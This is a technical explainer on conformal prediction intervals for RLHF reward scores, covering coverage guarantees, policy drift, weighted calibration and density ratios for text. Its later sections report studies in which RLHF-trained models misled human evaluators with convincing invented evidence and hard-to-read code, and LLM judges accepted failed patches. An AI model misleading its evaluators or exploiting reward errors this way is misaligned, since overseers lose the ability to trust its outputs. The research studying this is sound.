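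The 90% coverage is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over responses. For independent responses without ties, Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the coverage given a particular calibration set follows a Beta distribution with parameters (1 − α)(n + 1) and α(n + 1). With 99 labels and a 90% target, its standard deviation is 3 percentage points, and about 6% of calibration sets give coverage below 85%. With 999 labels, the standard deviation is just under 1 point. A developer who uses one calibration set for a whole training run should prefer the larger size, since a set with low coverage would affect every interval in the run.

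### Coverage on average and coverage for each response

The guarantee is marginal, so good coverage on common responses can make up for bad coverage on rare ones. Take plain and padded answers again, with five plain answers for every padded one. Suppose the interval contains the rating for 96% of plain answers but only 60% of padded ones. Overall coverage is then (5 × 96% + 60%)/6 = 90%, exactly on target.

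If the developer can recognise padding, they can fix this by computing a separate q for each kind of answer. The rank argument then applies within each group, so padded answers get 90% coverage too. But each group needs at least nine labels of its own for a finite interval at this target, and about 100 to bring the standard deviation of its coverage down to 3 percentage points.

Full conditional coverage requires 90% coverage for every individual response. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that no useful method can guarantee this for every distribution when the inputs are continuous. Any method that did would have to include each possible label with probability at least 90%, whatever the input, so its intervals would usually be infinitely long.

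The proof takes any input x and label y and alters the true distribution so that, with a tiny probability, it produces x with label y. A calibration set will almost never contain this added pair, so the method returns practically the same interval for x. But under the altered distribution x always has label y, so the interval must contain y with probability at least 1 − α. Since x and y were arbitrary, this holds for every input and label.

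Text is discrete, so the theorem does not strictly apply to responses, but in practice the obstacle is much the same. A calibration set rarely contains the same long response twice, so a separate q for each response would usually have to be computed from at most one label.

Conditional coverage would hold under any policy drift that is a covariate shift, just as exact scores would stay calibrated. Marginal coverage can change because it depends on the mix of responses. If training makes plain and padded answers equally common, coverage in the example falls to (96% + 60%)/2 = 78%, even though the reward model and q are unchanged.

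### Which label the interval contains

When the labels are human ratings, the interval covers the rating that an annotator from the same pool would give. A developer can check this by collecting ratings for new responses and counting how many fall inside their intervals. The guarantee does not extend to the response's actual quality, so if annotators overrate flattering answers, the interval is built to contain the inflated rating. If the labels are scores from a larger reward model or an LLM judge, the interval covers the score that model would give.

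Many preference datasets contain only choices between two responses. The Bradley–Terry reward behind those choices is not observed, so the developer cannot compute the error |true reward − predicted reward| for any calibration pair, which step 2 of the algorithm requires.

The observed label in such data is either "A better" or "B better", and split conformal prediction can produce a set of these two labels. A natural nonconformity score is −log p, where p is the probability that the reward model gave to the label the annotator chose. Suppose the 90th smallest of 99 scores corresponds to p = 0.3. The set for a new pair then contains every label to which the reward model gives a probability of at least 0.3. If it gives A an 80% chance of winning, the set is {A better}. If it gives A a 60% chance, the set contains both labels. (A very accurate reward model can have a threshold above 0.5, and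 then some close pairs get an empty set.)

For human preferences, such sets are often uninformative because they contain both labels. If no set is empty, the share of pairs whose sets miss the correct label equals the share with a single label times the error rate on those pairs. If the single labels are right 80% of the time, a 90% coverage target therefore means that half of all pairs get both labels. Bai and colleagues' reward model ranked only 67% of pairs from trained policies correctly, so many of those pairs would probably get both labels.

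### From preference sets to reward differences

*LatentCP-DPO* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses these sets to infer latent reward differences, assuming the Bradley–Terry formula is correct. The method first builds preference sets that miss the annotator's choice with probability at most γ, which is smaller than the final error level α. For each pair, it then keeps every reward difference under which the set would contain the choice with probability at least 1 − γ/α. The true difference fails this test in at most a fraction α of cases, because otherwise the sets would miss the choice more often than γ on average.

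When the set is {A better}, the result is

r(A) − r(B) ≥ log((α − γ)/γ)

With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.02, the difference is at least log 4, or about 1.39, so A wins at least 80% of the time. When the set contains both labels, the difference could be anything. Most preference sets will contain both because they now need 98% coverage. Even if single-label sets are right 90% of the time, at most a fifth of pairs can have one.

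The method is also sensitive to errors in the Bradley–Terry formula. If real preference probabilities differ from the formula's by Δ on average, the guaranteed error rate rises from α to α(1 + Δ/γ). In the example, an average difference of 2 percentage points lowers the guaranteed coverage from 90% to 80%. A developer cannot check the result directly, because the reward difference is never observed.

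Liu, Xu and colleagues use the sets in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The policy learns from the least favourable preference probabilities that each set allows, which keeps it from becoming overconfident in weakly supported preferences. Their main experiment used rankings of six responses, with α = 0.30 and γ = 0.20. At the same target coverage, the trained policy's sets of plausible rankings were 2.78% smaller than those from ordinary DPO, while its accuracy on pairs was almost the same (66.6% against 66.5%). For pairs, these levels of α and γ would be too loose to help, because the set {A better} would still allow A's chance of winning to be as low as one third. They trained only on fixed data and leave online training to future work.

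In *Conformal Feedback Alignment*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) build conformal sets over a language model's possible answers, rather than over preferences or rewards. An answer's nonconformity score is its negative log probability under the language model. When these probabilities are unavailable, the score depends mainly on how often the answer recurs among repeated samples. The method forms sets with 80% and 50% coverage and weights each preference pair according to which sets its two answers fall into. The weight multiplies the pair's contribution to training the reward model for PPO, or the policy itself in DPO.

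Across three language models, three datasets and both training methods, the weights raised the average grade from GPT-4o by 0.3 to 1.6 points out of 100. However, the coverage guarantee applies to whether a set includes a correct answer, not to the preference label or the reward model's score. In Liu, Xu and colleagues' comparison, an adaptation of this method had the same accuracy on pairs as ordinary DPO, 66.5%.

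### Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling

The simplest split conformal interval has the same width for every response, so it cannot show which scores deserve less trust. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes UARM, a method that gives reward scores intervals of varying width and uses the width to reduce the influence of uncertain scores in GRPO.

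The reward model predicts several quantiles of the rating instead of a single number. Eleven outputs, for example, give quantiles from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%. These divide the rating scale into ten bins, each of which should have about a 10% chance of containing the rating. The bins are narrow where the predicted ratings are dense and wide where they are sparse. The median serves as the reward.

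For each response and any number m, the method finds the shortest run of m adjacent bins. A calibration response's nonconformity score is the smallest m for which this run contains the actual rating. Pan and colleagues then apply the usual rule, so if the 90th smallest of 99 scores is 9, the interval for each new response is its own shortest run of nine bins.

The proof of marginal coverage uses the rank argument and assumes that the policy's new responses are exchangeable with the calibration set. It also assumes that the shortest run of m + 1 bins contains the shortest run of m. This holds when the predicted distribution has a single peak, but it can fail when annotators split into two groups.

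Another theorem gives approximate conditional coverage as the calibration set grows. It avoids the impossibility result by assuming that the predicted quantiles approach the true ones. Even then, the intervals can be wrong on a small share of responses. That share is small under the calibration distribution, but training could make those responses common.

To use the intervals in GRPO, Pan and colleagues treat each width as a measure of noise in the reward. For response i, with V as the variance of the rewards in its group, they compute

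noise_i = (width_i / z)²

signal = max(0, V − average noise) + ζ

advantage_i = signal/(signal + noise_i) · (r_i − group mean)/√signal

where z is 1.645 for a 90% interval and ζ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The first factor of the advantage is close to 1 for a narrow interval and close to 0 for a very wide one.

The noise formula divides the full width by z. For normally distributed errors, a 90% interval extends 1.645 standard deviations on each side, so its full width is twice that. The formula therefore doubles the estimated standard deviation of the noise and quadruples the estimated variance. If a group has V = 1 and every reward has a noise variance of 0.16, the method would estimate the noise at 0.64 and the signal at 0.36, when the signal should be 0.84. It would then multiply each reward's distance from the mean by 0.6 instead of the correct 0.92. If the true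 standard deviation of the noise is more than half that of the group's rewards, the estimated signal drops to ζ and the group has almost no effect on the policy.

The width also isn't a measure of the reward model's error, since an interval should be wide when annotators disagree about a response, even if the predicted median is exactly right. And a reward model that overrates padded answers can give them narrow intervals, because it learned its quantiles from responses in which such answers were rare.

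Pan and colleagues illustrate the method with four answers to a request for a brief, practical tip. The reward model scores a helpful answer 8.0 and a long, repetitive one 20.0, which raises the group mean to 9.0. Ordinary GRPO therefore gives the helpful answer an advantage of −0.15 and the repetitive one +1.66. A wide interval around the repetitive answer's score would shrink its advantage towards zero. But UARM still subtracts the unweighted mean of 9.0, so the helpful answer's advantage would remain negative.

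Their experiments use datasets of responses rated for helpfulness (HelpSteer), overall quality (UltraFeedback) and severity of harm (PKU-SafeRLHF). For each dataset, they set aside 20% of the training data for calibration, ranked the test responses by estimated uncertainty, and measured how well the predictions matched the ratings on the most certain half. The table gives R², the share of the variation in ratings that the predictions explain.

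| R² on the most certain half | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random half, no uncertainty estimate | 0.357 | 0.563 | 0.850 |
| Split conformal | 0.378 | 0.609 | 0.866 |
| Weighted conformal | 0.438 | 0.646 | 0.883 |
| Adaptive conformal | 0.476 | 0.678 | 0.905 |
| Best of the other methods | 0.527 | 0.770 | 0.955 |
| UARM | 0.543 | 0.794 | 0.985 |

UARM also had the lowest mean squared error on all three datasets, including 0.013 on PKU-SafeRLHF, where the next best method had 0.042. Its interval widths are therefore useful for finding reliable predictions on familiar data. R² is an imperfect way to compare the methods because each is scored on the half of the test set it selects, and a high R² is easier to reach on a half with more varied ratings. The results do not include coverage, so they don't show whether the 90% intervals contained 90% of the ratings.

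Pan and colleagues claim in the abstract that UARM reduces reward hacking and improves the aligned model, but the reported experiments do not train a policy. They acknowledge that they still need to evaluate online training more broadly and that severe distribution shift during policy optimisation may make the intervals less reliable. They leave adaptive calibration during training to future work. Weighted and adaptive conformal prediction were designed for changing distributions, but the test responses here came from the same datasets as the calibration responses. The two methods' lower results therefore do not show how they would compare with UARM under policy drift.

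### How much coverage drift can cost

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. Once q is fixed, coverage is the probability of the event that the error is at most q. Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, use this to show that a change in distribution can lower coverage by at most the total variation distance between the calibration and test distributions.

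Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, prove a more general result that makes no assumption about the joint distribution of the data. For independent data points, it bounds the loss of coverage by about twice the average total variation distance between the distributions of each calibration point and the test point. This bound is up to twice as loose when all calibration responses come from one policy, but it also applies when they come from several. A variant with fixed weights lets the developer give more weight to responses from policies closer to the current one.

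They also measured the loss of coverage on Australian electricity data that drifted over two and a half years. A standard conformal method with a 90% target covered 85.2% of the outcomes. After they shuffled the same data into random order, which restores exchangeability, the method covered 89.9%.

Pinsker's inequality turns a KL divergence into a limit on the total variation distance:

total variation ≤ √(KL/2)

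If the prompts and the labelling standard stay the same, the KL divergence here is the one between the current policy and the source policy. To limit the loss of coverage to 5 percentage points, √(KL/2) must be at most 0.05, so the KL divergence can be at most 0.005 nats. This limit applies to a whole response, so a 1,000-token response can average at most 0.000005 nats per token.

Even mild optimisation exceeds this budget. Best-of-N selection with N = 2 gives a KL divergence of log 2 − 1/2, or 0.19 nats, which is nearly 40 times as large. Reinforcement learning runs can reach tens of nats. From 2 nats upwards, Pinsker's inequality gives no useful bound, because it allows any loss up to 100 percentage points.

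The bound gives the worst-case loss of coverage. Drift in an arbitrary direction would rarely do so much damage, but policy training favours responses that the reward model overrates, which makes large losses more likely. In Dandapanthula and colleagues' toy model, for example, training raises the share of bad outputs from 1% to 60%. Split conformal prediction on the base model's outputs would almost certainly give q = 0, because the judge makes no error on good outputs. The intervals would then cover 99% of outputs before training and 40% after it. This 59-point loss equals the total variation distance, so it is the largest the bound allows, even though the KL divergence is only 2.1 nats.

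### Why the shift in errors may be smaller

Coverage depends on the responses only through their nonconformity scores. A policy could change its tone, vocabulary and formatting so much that the total variation distance between old and new responses is close to 1, and coverage would not change if the reward model's errors kept the same distribution.

Barber and colleagues therefore state their main bound in terms of the errors and derive the version for full data points from it. In one of their examples, a linear model has inputs that depend on one another over time, while the label noise stays the same. As the dataset grows, the shift in the errors shrinks towards zero, but the shift in the data does not.

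Coverage depends only on whether the error exceeds a threshold, so the bound can be tightened further. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) replaces total variation with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. It includes a case in which the total variation bound guarantees nothing, while the new bound still allows an interval with 90% coverage in large samples.

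This effect is moderate for plain and padded answers. When the share of padded answers rises from one sixth to one half, the total variation distance between the old and new mixes is 33 percentage points. Coverage falls by only 12 points, from 90% to 78%, because the interval still contains the ratings of most padded answers.

However, a developer needs labels for the new responses to know how far the errors have shifted, since an error is the difference between a prediction and a label. Correia and Louizos bound the shift without these labels. They compute the nonconformity score for every label a new input could have, and use the lowest and highest scores as limits on the true score. They acknowledge that the resulting bounds can be loose.

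These limits would be very loose for ratings. On a ten-point scale, a response with a predicted rating of 7.1 has an error of 0.1 if the true rating is 7 and 6.1 if it is 1. With q = 1.2, every prediction within the scale has at least one possible rating inside its interval and at least one outside it, so the limits allow any coverage from 0% to 100%. Correia and Louizos also try a narrower range, whose lower limit comes from labels drawn from the model's own predicted probabilities. This range usually held in their image experiments, but it isn't guaranteed to, and it relies on the predictions that policy training may have made unreliable.

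Without labels or further assumptions, the developer cannot tell whether coverage has risen or fallen. If training makes responses easier to rate, errors shrink and the old intervals become wider than necessary. The developer could estimate current coverage by labelling 100 independently sampled on-policy responses. If coverage is near 90%, the standard error would be about 3 percentage points.

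## Weighted conformal prediction when the shift is known

If a developer knows how much policy training has changed the probability of each response, they can correct the intervals without collecting new labels. Weighted conformal prediction does this by counting a calibration response more heavily if the current policy is more likely than the source policy to write it, and less heavily if it is less likely. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method and proved that it keeps coverage at or above 1 − α under covariate shift.

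### The weighted quantile

A response's weight is its density ratio, with the current policy's probability on top and the source policy's below. When both policies answer prompts from the same pool, the probability of the prompt cancels. To put an interval around a new reward score, the developer takes five steps:

1. Compute the error |rating − prediction| and the weight of each of the n calibration responses.
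2. Compute the weight of the new response and attach it to an error of infinity, since its real error is unknown.
3. Divide all n + 1 weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1.
4. Go through the errors from smallest to largest, adding up their weights, and let q be the error at which the total reaches 1 − α.
5. Give the new response the interval from its prediction − q to its prediction + q.

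With equal weights, this is ordinary split conformal prediction. Multiplying every ratio by the same constant changes nothing, because step 3 divides it out.

If 100 of 120 calibration responses are plain and 20 are padded, and the current policy writes both kinds equally often, each plain response gets a weight of (1/2)/(5/6) = 0.6 and each padded response gets (1/2)/(1/6) = 3. Each kind therefore has a total weight of 60. The unweighted interval covered only 78% of this new mix. The weighted method gives a larger q, which might cover 98% of plain responses and 82% of padded ones. Coverage on the new mix then returns to 90%, but the guarantee is still marginal, so coverage of padded responses can stay below the target.

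When the new response's normalised weight exceeds α, the n finite errors have a total weight below 1 − α. The running total then reaches 1 − α only at the infinite error from step 2, so the interval contains every possible rating. This happens when the current policy writes a response that was very rare under the source policy. The calibration set has too little evidence about such responses to support a narrower interval.

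### Why reweighting restores coverage

Suppose we shuffle n + 1 labelled responses, n from the source policy and one from the current policy. The probability that response i is the new one is proportional to its probability under the current policy times the probabilities of all the others under the source policy. Dividing by the probability of all n + 1 responses under the source policy leaves the ratio of response i's current-policy probability to its source-policy probability, which is its weight. The label probabilities cancel because covariate shift leaves them unchanged. Response i is the new one with probability equal to its normalised weight, whereas under ordinary exchangeability this probability would be 1/(n + 1).

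The new error is a random draw from the n + 1 errors, with the normalised weights as probabilities. With probability at least 1 − α, it is no larger than the weighted 1 − α quantile of those errors. The developer doesn't know the new error, but replacing it with infinity when computing the quantile cannot lower the quantile, so coverage is still at least 1 − α. Tibshirani and colleagues call data with this structure weighted exchangeable.

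Coverage can exceed the target by more than in split conformal prediction, where the excess is below 1/(n + 1) if there are no ties. A single response can carry a large share of the total weight, so the running total in step 4 may jump from well below 1 − α to well above it.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 noise measurements from airfoils, using about a quarter of them for calibration. They created a shift by resampling the test data in proportion to an exponential function of the inputs, the same form of reweighting that a KL-penalised objective applies to the reference policy. With a 90% target, ordinary intervals covered an average of 82.2% of the shifted data over 5,000 random splits, while weighted intervals with the exact ratios covered 90.8%. The airfoil data had only five input variables, though, whereas a response can have hundreds of tokens.

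### Effective sample size

In the airfoil test, coverage varied more between splits with the weights than it did without any shift, because fewer points had a real influence on q. The effective sample size estimates how many unweighted labels would give about the same precision:

effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw²

The effective sample size is (Σwᵢ)²/Σwᵢ², where both sums run over the n calibration responses. It equals n if all the weights are equal and is close to 1 if one response has nearly all the weight. For the 120 plain and padded answers, 100 with weight 0.6 and 20 with weight 3, it is 120²/(100 · 0.6² + 20 · 3²), or about 67. The formula is a rule of thumb, but it worked well on the airfoil data. When Tibshirani and colleagues ran the unweighted method without a shift on a calibration set of the effective size, the spread in coverage closely matched that of the weighted method.

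### Best-of-N sampling

Best-of-N selection is one of the few changes of policy for which the density ratio has a simple formula. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the probability that a given response wins. Let F be the probability that one response from the source policy scores no higher than this one, and F⁻ the probability that it scores strictly lower. The best of N responses scores no higher than this one only if all N do, which has probability F^N. If no two different responses have the same score, the response therefore wins with probability

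F^N − (F⁻)^N

Its probability under the source policy is F − F⁻. When each individual response is improbable, as with long text, F and F⁻ are almost equal. The ratio is then the derivative of u^N, where u is the response's score quantile among the source policy's responses to the same prompt:

w = N · u^(N−1)

The ratio never exceeds N, because a response can be selected only if it is among the N samples, and the chance of that is at most N times its original probability. The ratio can stay far below N on prompts with few possible answers. In Beirami and colleagues' example of two equally likely outputs, the better one's probability can at most double, however large N is.

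For best-of-16 sampling, the median response has a weight of 0.0005, a response at the 90th percentile has a weight of 3.3, and the best has a weight of 16. On average, the top tenth of the calibration responses has 81% of the total weight. Without weighting, a 90% interval could cover only 0.9^16, or 19%, of the best-of-16 responses if the 10% of source responses outside it were the highest-scoring ones.

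The average weight is 1 and the average squared weight is N²/(2N − 1), so the effective sample size is about n(2N − 1)/N². For N = 16 this is 31/256 of the labels, or 12%, so 1,000 labels give an effective sample size of about 121.

The top-scoring responses also need a large calibration set to get finite intervals. Since the average weight is 1, the n calibration weights sum to about n. A new response with a weight of 16 has a normalised weight of 16/(n + 16), which is at most 0.1 if n is at least 144. With only 100 labels, about a third of best-of-16 responses would get an infinite interval, and with 50 labels about two thirds would. Because the sum of the weights varies, about half of all calibration sets with 144 labels have a sum below 144 and still give infinite intervals to the very highest scores. Reducing that share to 5% takes a little over 200 labels.

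The developer can estimate u by sampling and scoring more responses to the same prompt, which requires computation but no labels. The estimates of u have to be accurate near the top of its range because the weight nearly doubles between the 95th and 99th percentiles.

### Calibrating at a stricter level

A developer who knows only that the ratio never exceeds some bound B can use a simpler method, ordinary split conformal prediction with α/B in place of α. Each response outside the interval is at most B times as common under the current policy as under the source policy, so the miss rate can grow by at most a factor of B and is still at most α after the shift. Pournaderi (2026) gives this proof in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* and credits the method to Park and colleagues.

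For best-of-16 selection and a 90% target, the developer would calibrate at a miscoverage level of 0.1/16, or 0.625%. The table compares the two methods at the same target, with the sum of the weights set to its average.

| N | Effective sample size, share of labels | Labels for finite intervals, weighted | Labels for finite intervals, calibrating at α/N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 18 | 19 |
| 4 | 44% | 36 | 39 |
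| 16 | 12% | 144 | 159 |
| 64 | 3% | 576 | 639 |

Both methods need about the same number of labels for finite intervals, but the stricter level usually makes the intervals much wider. With 159 labels and N = 16, q is the largest of the 159 errors. If errors are unrelated to scores, the intervals cover about 99.4% of best-of-16 responses, although the target is 90%. The extra width is necessary only if the reward model makes its largest errors on the responses it scores highest. In the extreme case, the 0.625% of source responses outside the interval are the highest-scoring ones, and the miss rate after selection is 9.5%, just under the 10% limit.

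According to Pournaderi, Park and colleagues' main proposal is to keep each calibration response with probability w/B. The remaining responses follow the current policy's distribution, so unweighted methods work on them. With N = 16, this would leave about 62 of 1,000 labels. Because the selection is random, two people with the same data would get different intervals.

These sample sizes also affect how far coverage can stray for the developer's one calibration set, and Pournaderi gives a formula for the variance. Without a shift, coverage from 1,000 labels has a standard deviation of just under 1 percentage point. For weighted best-of-16 intervals, the standard deviation is 2.7 points if errors are unrelated to scores, in line with the effective sample size of 121. If the largest errors are on the highest-scoring responses, it rises to 3.6 points, about the same as with only 69 labels and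 no shift. Best-of-N selection favours responses that the reward model overrates, so the usual effective sample size is probably optimistic here.

The largest ratio can also make a shift look worse than it is. In Pournaderi's main example, a group makes up 0.05% of the calibration distribution and 1% of the new one, so its ratio is about 21. The rest of the distribution hardly changes, and the effective sample size is still 83% of the labels. Calibrating at α/21 would be far too cautious when the group is this small.

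### Responses the source policy never writes

The coverage theorem assumes that the source policy gives positive probability to every response the current policy can produce. A language model in principle gives every sequence of tokens some probability, but developers often sample only from the most likely next tokens, which gives many sequences a probability of exactly zero. A response that only the current policy can produce has an infinite ratio, so its interval is also infinite, which is correct but uninformative.

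The problem is easier to miss when the developer looks only at the calibration set. Suppose that 30% of the current policy's responses have a style that the source policy never produces. No calibration response has this style, so all the calibration weights are finite and may look unremarkable. But their average will be about 0.7 instead of 1, because the calibration set represents only 70% of what the current policy writes. Normalising the weights hides this, so checking their average first is worthwhile. A style with a tiny but positive source probability causes almost the same problem, because a calibration set of ordinary size will probably contain no examples of it.

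### When the standard for labels changes

Weighting cannot correct labels that are out of date because the raters or guidelines have changed, and replacing an LLM judge can also make labels out of date. *FIGS* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-4o and then Gemini 3.8 Flash graded identical answers with the same prompt. A benchmark that used these grades to identify sycophantic conversations flagged 93 of 400 with GPT-4o as the grader and 40 with Gemini. In 11 cases, the assistant had kept to a correct position, but GPT-4o marked its reply as incorrect because the wording or format differed from the reference answer. If a developer calibrates on one judge's ratings and then switches to another judge, coverage could fall even if the policy has not changed.

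### Raters who accept wrong answers

Training the policy can make raters' mistakes more common without violating the covariate shift assumption. A rater who approves a persuasive wrong answer after training might well have approved the same answer before training, when the policy rarely wrote it. In that case, the weighted interval still covers the rating at the stated rate, but the rating is wrong more often.

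The human study in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* gives the most direct evidence. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage or ten minutes to judge a program. Reinforcement learning raised their approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the task and reward, while the share of correct answers barely changed. The table shows how often evaluators approved the model's answers to questions it got wrong both before and after training.

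| Task and training reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Passage questions, reward model trained on evaluations of this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passage questions, reward model trained on general chat preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models cited invented evidence more convincingly and wrote programs that were harder to read. One such program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the dataset's own tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, and its error was easy to find. Models trained on true correctness misled evaluators much less often when they were wrong, so the flawed rewards were probably responsible. The models had only 7 billion parameters, and evaluators with more time might have caught more of the errors.

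On the programming task, evaluators misjudged 31.3% of programs before training and 45.7% after it. Suppose each conformal set contains a single verdict, "correct" or "incorrect", and matches the evaluator's verdict 90% of the time. Coverage of the true verdict would then be between 59% and 79% before training, and between 44% and 64% after it.

LLM judges have a similar weakness. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) finds that a judge who hears an argument for only one side errs mostly by accepting wrong answers. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) compares the verdicts of three unchanged judges with test results for 35 publicly released coding agents on 250 software issues. The judges accepted failed patches more often when they came from more capable agents, even after Li accounted for the task. A follow-up with eight configurations of another agent found the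 same pattern. Both comparisons are observational, so they do not show what caused it.

Li also tested a common correction for a judge's pass rate, which uses the judge's error rates on an agent's previous version. The correction raised the error in comparisons between versions from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points. To see why, suppose a judge accepts 80% of good patches from both versions, but 20% of failed patches from the old version and 30% from the new one. If half of the new patches fail, the extra acceptances raise the judged pass rate by 5 points. The correction divides by the old difference between the two acceptance rates, 0.8 − 0.2, which turns those 5 points into 8.3. It also magnifies sampling noise in the measured error rates, so the judge's changed behaviour may explain only part of the increase.

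That correction assumes that the judge accepts the same share of failed patches from every agent. Weighted conformal prediction assumes instead that a given patch has the same chance of passing the tests whoever wrote it. This assumption is much safer when the labels are test results. A calibration set needs only hundreds of labels, so a developer can collect better ones than those used to train the reward model, for example from a full test suite or from experts without a time limit.

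### When the policy depends on the calibration data

The proof of weighted coverage also assumes that the calibration responses are independent of the new response. Reinforcement learning can break this assumption, because the labels shape the reward model, the reward model shapes the policy, and the policy generates the new response. Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, call this feedback covariate shift. They study protein design, where an engineer fits a model to measured proteins and uses it to propose a better protein. The properties of each protein stay the same, but the choice of the new protein depends on the measurements, including their random errors.

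Suppose annotators happen to overrate a few padded answers. The reward model learns to overrate padding, and the policy then writes more of it. If the overrated answers are also used for calibration, the reward model's predictions match their inflated ratings, so the measured errors are small. The errors are much larger on new padded answers, which other annotators rate more accurately.

Fannjiang and colleagues prove that coverage can be restored without a separate calibration set, but their method requires a great deal of computation. It leaves out each labelled example in turn, adds the new input with each possible label, and computes the distribution of new inputs the resulting model would have produced. With 1,000 labelled examples and a ten-point scale, this would require about 10,000 reward models, each with its own policy training run. Their shortcuts for simpler models, such as ridge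 regression, do not apply to training a language model.

Holding out a calibration set is a much easier solution. Once training is finished, the policy is a fixed distribution and the calibration responses are independent of anything it writes, so only ordinary covariate shift remains. This requires that the developer never used the calibration labels to fit the reward model, set the KL coefficient, decide when to stop training or choose between checkpoints. The same set can then be used at many checkpoints, and the guarantee holds at each one separately.

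The dependence returns if results from the calibration set influence later training. Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, call this multistep feedback covariate shift, in which each round's inputs can depend on all the data from earlier rounds. A developer would cause it by adding the calibration labels to the reward model's training data before the next round. Pan and colleagues' UARM would also cause it, because its calibrated interval widths affect the policy's updates. In UARM, the calibration set affects the policy only through one whole number, the number of bins in each interval, so the loss of coverage is probably small.

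Prinster and colleagues prove that conformal prediction can in theory handle any such dependence, but the general method needs the joint probability of the data in every possible order, and 100 data points have more than 10^157 orders. They also derive practical versions for active learning and for design tasks, where the rule that selects new inputs is known. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that choosing a policy because its intervals look good creates a further dependence, which these versions do not handle.

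A simpler precaution is to divide the labels between rounds and keep each part unused until its round. With 1,000 labels and five rounds, each round would have 200, which is barely enough at a 90% target to give finite intervals to the highest-scoring best-of-16 responses.

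## Why density ratios are hard to obtain for text

Weighted conformal prediction needs a density ratio for every calibration response and every new one. Language models compute a probability for each token they write, so a developer who has kept both the source policy and the current policy can calculate a response's probability under each and divide the two. But these ratios vary so much that thousands of calibration labels can provide less information than a single label on a response from the current policy.

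### Multiplying token ratios

The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so the density ratio is the product of the token ratios, and small differences compound. If the current policy gives every token of a 1,000-token response 1.01 times the probability that the source policy did, the density ratio is 1.01^1000, or about 21,000. *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the established name for this problem, the curse of the horizon.

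A simple model shows what this does to a calibration set. Suppose that over the source policy's responses, log w follows a normal distribution with variance s². Weights average 1 under the source policy, which fixes the mean of log w at −s²/2. Over the current policy's responses, log w then has the same variance and a mean of +s²/2. That mean is the KL divergence, so KL = s²/2. The average squared weight under the source policy is exp(s²), and the effective sample size is therefore a fraction

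1/exp(s²) = exp(−2 · KL)

of the labels.

| KL divergence (nats) | Effective sample size, share of labels | Labels needed for an effective sample size of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 82% | 122 |
| 0.5 | 37% | 272 |
| 1 | 14% | 739 |
| 2 | 1.8% | 5,460 |
| 5 | 0.005% | 2.2 million |

At 5 nats, 10,000 labels have a theoretical effective sample size of 0.45. The effective size of an actual sample cannot fall below 1, but a theoretical value this low means that the sample will usually lack the responses that matter. Half of the total weight belongs to 0.08% of the source policy's responses, and the median response has a weight of 0.007.

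This model is idealised, and real ratios can be better or worse behaved. For example, best-of-16 selection has a KL divergence of 1.8 nats. The formula then gives an effective sample size of 2.5%, but the true figure is 12% because no ratio can exceed 16.

In reinforcement learning, assuming that log ratios are normally distributed can overestimate the effective sample size. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-1.7B on responses from a frozen copy of its starting weights and measured the density ratio for each token. The effective sample size fell below half the actual sample size at step 11, when the average log ratio was −0.15 nats per token. With normally distributed log ratios, it would have stayed above half until the average reached −0.35. A few tokens had much more extreme ratios than a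 normal distribution predicts.

The density ratio for a whole response is the product of hundreds of per-token ratios. Huang and colleagues tracked the effective sample size of whole-response weights while training a 7-billion-parameter model on maths problems. It declined and then collapsed, after which the KL divergence spiked and accuracy dropped sharply. The training responses came from policies at most ten updates old, and a calibration set usually has to last for far more updates than that.

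Developers often avoid the product of per-token ratios during training by correcting each token separately. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that this corrects the distribution of the next token given the text before it, but not the distribution of that earlier text. A reward model scores whole responses, so intervals for its scores require the full product.

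### Off-policy corrected reward modeling

Ackermann and colleagues' method, off-policy corrected reward modeling, uses density ratios to retrain the reward model rather than to correct its intervals. Even with unlimited data, ordinary training finds the reward model that best fits pairs of responses from the source policy rather than the current one. This makes the estimate statistically inconsistent, and the policy updates computed from its rewards are generally inconsistent too.

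The correction multiplies each pair's loss by w(A) · w(B), the product of the two responses' density ratios. As the number of pairs N grows, the loss of the retrained reward model on the current policy's pairs approaches the lowest that any choice of its parameters could give. With probability at least 1 − δ, the excess over that minimum is at most

4W · R + W · C · √(2 ln(2/δ)/N)

where W is the largest possible weight, C is the largest possible loss on one pair, and R measures how flexible the reward model is and shrinks as N grows.

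Both terms grow in proportion to W. Ackermann and colleagues use 278,496 pairs. With that many pairs, at 95% confidence, the second term alone exceeds C once W passes about 190, and the bound is then useless because no loss can be larger than C. A pair in which both responses have a density ratio of 14 is enough to reach this point, since 14 × 14 = 196. In the normal model, using pairs also squares the ratio of effective to actual sample size, which becomes exp(−4 · KL). At 1 nat, the effective sample size is only 1.8% of the number of pairs.

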